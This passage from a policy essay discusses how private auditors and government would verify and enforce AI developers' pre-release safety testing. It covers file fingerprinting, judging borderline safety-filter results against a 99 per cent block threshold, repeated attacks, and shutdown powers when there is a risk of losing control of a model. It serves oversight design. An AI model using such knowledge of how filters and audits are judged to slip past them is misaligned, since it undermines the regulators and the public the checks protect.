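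An assigned private auditor can gather most of the evidence. The work recurs with every release and mostly concerns ordinary facts, such as when the test took place and whether it ended early. The auditor can compare digital fingerprints of the model's files to confirm that the company tested the same version it released. Questions about how to make a weapon should stay with government testers. With 24 releases a year across six developers, a small public team could repeat the checks on a third of them, or eight a year.

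Judging the evidence requires both the auditor and the government. The auditor can decide whether the company ran the right test before the release, but whether the result is a pass can be less clear. Suppose a plan requires a filter to block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and 8 out of 1,000 get through in the test. The filter blocked 99.2 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 98.6 per cent. An auditor who wants to keep the company happy could call that a pass, and a cautious one could call it a failure. The government should settle such cases and publish the rule it used, so that every developer faces the same one. It should also decide whether 99 per cent is good enough when a determined attacker can try hundreds of times.

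Only the government should enforce the clause. A private body that could order a developer to withdraw a model would have great power over that company and its competitors, and voters could not remove it. The emergency shutdown that California's report proposes would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. A skipped test would rarely meet that standard, so the regulator also needs a milder power, like NOPSEMA's improvement notices, to make the company run the missing test within days and restrict the model until the model passes.
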